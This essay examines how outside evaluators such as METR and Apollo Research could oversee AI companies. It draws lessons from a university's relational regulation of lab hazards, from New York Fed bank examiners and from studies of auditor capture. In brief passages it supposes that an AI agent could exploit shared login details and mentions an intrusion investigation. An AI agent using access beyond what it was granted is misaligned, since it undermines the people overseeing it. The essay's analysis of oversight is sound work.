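Eastern's specialists in radiation, chemicals and biological hazards at first saw the university's coordinators as interlopers. The coordinators had to check whether chemicals were stored "appropriately", but the official checklist didn't explain what that meant. An administrator arranged weekly meetings where they could complain about professors, but within half an hour of the first one they were working out answers together.

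Specialists gave the coordinators conflicting advice about what scientists could pour down the sink, so the coordinators asked anyone who might know, including scientists, maintenance workers and a coordinator's spouse. Many scientists believed that equipment downstairs purified whatever they poured away, which one coordinator called "alchemy in the basement". This had once been true of one building and partly true of several from the 1960s, but renovations had removed or disconnected some of the treatment tanks. Scientists who changed buildings had also kept their old habits, so a professor who looked careless might have been following advice that was correct in her old laboratory.

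The coordinators got the university to put a sticker above its sinks listing 11 kinds of substance that scientists could pour down the drain. Scientists had to bottle everything else. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators agreed that the list was imperfect, but they wanted a clear rule that people would follow. They planned to make exceptions for laboratories with a working treatment system.

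Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation: keeping practice close to a rule through ongoing working relationships instead of strict enforcement. The coordinators compared problems, asked how people really worked, pieced together the answers and settled on solutions the scientists could accept. They needed to understand whose work depended on whose, including the work of plumbers, but they didn't need to be friends with the scientists.

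Relational regulation can resemble decoupling because both leave a gap between what the rules require and what people do. The difference here was that the coordinators looked for the gap, tried to narrow it, and posted their compromise where any inspector could read it. The EPA returned in the seventh year and certified the university, while acknowledging that people didn't follow every rule all the time.

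The EPA's certification is only moderate evidence of success. Before the official audit, safety staff held a rehearsal and chose the worst offenders for interviews, partly to reduce the chance that the real auditors would pick them. Eastern also had no spills on record before the reform, so the study can't show that the reform prevented any.

### Could the same approach work at an AI company?

Huising and Silbey think relational regulation needs unscheduled time, managers who don't interfere much, and outside inspectors who will come back. Eastern's coordinators had few fixed duties beyond some meetings and inspecting each laboratory twice a year. A safety officer who has to clear a launch by Friday can't spend weeks tracing an AI company's old infrastructure. If she had the time, she might discover that many research tasks share one set of login details, as they did at OpenAI, and persuade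 the engineers to change this before an agent exploits it.

The coordinators also had easier questions to answer. They could find out how much bleach makes blood safe to pour away, but there is no established standard for how much testing makes a new model safe to release. Without one, a practical compromise is more likely to end up being whatever the engineers find convenient. Staying close to a rule is also good enough only if small departures do little harm. A badly labeled bottle usually does little harm, but one lapse in guarding a dangerous model could hurt people far outside the company.

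Even a company that succeeded might not know why. Eastern's senior managers praised the best coordinators for their personal talent and didn't notice how much those coordinators relied on one another. A manager who made the same mistake could easily cancel the weekly meeting to save time.

### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Eastern's coordinators had the EPA's backing. In late 2026, AI companies began inviting in outsiders they chose themselves. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four organizations study the behavior or inner workings of AI models.

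Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for letting outside evaluators into laboratories. Until recently, these evaluators often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

The two clearest sets of terms are those for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo Research at OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe METR's terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of Apollo's.

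| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can speak to |
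| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports, but needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what staff say |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can dispute this publicly | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

OpenAI's other agreements are narrower or less detailed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will help debug training runs and will publish what it finds, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so it is partly a supplier to the people it assesses.

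Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that he hasn't delivered it, noting that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz also concludes that Altman hasn't kept the promise. He is still glad that OpenAI is voluntarily admitting credible evaluators.

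OpenAI's rule about staff conversations may matter more than the number of documents Apollo can read. Suppose an employee mentions that her team switched off a safeguard for a week. If Apollo can't prove this another way, it must ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, and Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses. But the employee may expect her managers to guess who talked. According to HeadTopics, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company hasn't approved in advance.

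OpenAI can end Apollo's or Transluce's stay by not renewing it, and no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. Both companies have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, but either could replace a harsh evaluator with a gentler one without breaking it. Evaluators also have to negotiate the right to publish. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish before Anthropic became more flexible. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

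Even generous access has limited value for people who don't have time to use it. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had six days on site and handed much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. An evaluator with too much to read will ask the staff where to look, and they can then steer her without meaning to.

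### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company concedes the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes, whereas METR can only publish. Even with that power behind them, resident examiners have sometimes deferred to banks.

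After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to investigate why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people there. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to contradict their own bosses. One person recalled seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring experts who would ask difficult questions.

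Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed as an expert examiner in 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firmwide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her after seven months because she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica and the radio program This American Life made parts of them public in 2014. In one recording, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal "legal but shady", though his team didn't stop it.

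The New York Fed categorically rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. Goldman said its approach to conflicts of interest had long been comprehensive. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit before her account could be tested at trial, partly because the guidance she had tried to enforce wasn't a law or regulation.

Segarra's case is one disputed dismissal, and her recordings can't show how colleagues judged her work overall. Beim's report is better evidence because the New York Fed commissioned it and had no obvious reason to want its examiners to look timid. Both accounts suggest that the pressure came partly from the examiners' own superiors. METR's evaluators could face similar pressure, because their superiors will want access to Anthropic's next model.

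### How an inspector comes to see things the company's way

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. This can happen without bribery. An evaluator who eats lunch with a company's engineers for a year will probably come to think they are clever and well-meaning. She may be right, but she will find it harder to question their work. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and he thinks people are especially open to it when they admire the other group's status.

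She also needs people to answer her messages. A blunt report might not get her thrown out, but staff could become slower and more careful with her, which would make her next report worse. She can therefore tell herself that going easy on a small problem will help her find a big one later. This is sometimes true, and Eastern's coordinators reasoned in much the same way.

The prospect of a future job can also tempt inspectors, since a leading AI company can pay far more than a nonprofit. Since 2004, US law has made senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they recently oversaw. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include "cool off periods" and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

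The prospect of a private-sector job doesn't always make inspectors lenient. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied the careers of American bank regulators and found that more left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. Banks may have wanted people who understood difficult rules. An AI company might similarly hire an evaluator whose findings embarrassed it, though she would then no longer be monitoring the company.

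### Checking whether a company keeps its own promises

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more limited kind of inspection, in which an outsider would check whether a company follows its own safety framework but would not judge whether the framework is good enough. Such a review could detect that a company is breaking its own rules, but would miss unsafe practices that the rules allow. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

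No existing type of firm is an ideal reviewer. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, which seems sensible, although one contributor to the proposal works for METR and so has an interest in the answer. Their minimal version of the review would not delay any releases. The more ambitious version would happen every year, include staff interviews, and delay some releases until the company complied in key areas.

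Reviewers want to keep their clients, particularly large ones, and this can make them too positive. Their wish to protect their reputation counteracts this. Companies also have a legitimate security reason to limit what reviewers see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

Employees may also censor themselves in front of a reviewer. Some fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, and some doubt that speaking up would change anything. Others worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or about creating evidence that the company knew of a danger, which could help someone sue it.

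Shared rewards can also discourage staff from reporting problems. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups sometimes acted dishonestly when every member gained from it, and suggest that a launch or a rising share price could have a similar effect. An engineer who tells a reviewer about a skipped test may reduce the value of her friends' shares as well as her own. But employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. The proposal recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what staff are allowed to say.

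### Rotation, pay, interviews and the board

Rotating inspectors is the most direct way to stop friendships from affecting their judgment. In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories in global supply chains, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some factories had probably improved between visits, but familiarity may also have made auditors more lenient.

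Rotation also loses knowledge of the site. Eastern's coordinators would have learned little about the plumbing if they had moved on every few months. METR could replace two of its six people at Anthropic every six months, so that each stayed for a year and a half and four always knew the place. This wouldn't reduce the influence of job prospects, since an evaluator who is about to leave may be thinking about them even more.

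The best evidence for paying inspectors from outside the organization they inspect comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

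The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the pay mattered on its own. Random assignment may have been just as important, because an auditor couldn't win more work by pleasing the factory. AI companies still choose their evaluators. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, which should make it less dependent on any company's money but doesn't give it access to a laboratory. Donors can also create social pressure, especially when they belong to the same community as the evaluators.

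METR has proposed that AI companies allow private interviews, which relieve an employee's fear of what her manager and colleagues will think. These interviews work only if nobody can identify the source afterwards, which is hard to ensure when only three people knew about a problem and one of them spent an hour with the evaluator. Interviewing a large random sample as well as the people most likely to know about problems would help, because an invitation would no longer suggest that someone had complained. But an employee who loves her team, or whose savings are in the company's shares, still has reasons to keep quiet in a private interview.

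Direct access to the board prevents managers from softening the evaluator's findings on the way up. It also lets her report to people who can delay a launch, which most readers of a public report can't do. But directors get much of their information from the chief executive, and may find it awkward to side with an outsider against someone they chose. They could make this easier by meeting her regularly without executives in the room, so that a meeting doesn't signal a crisis. They could usefully ask her what she would have examined with another month.
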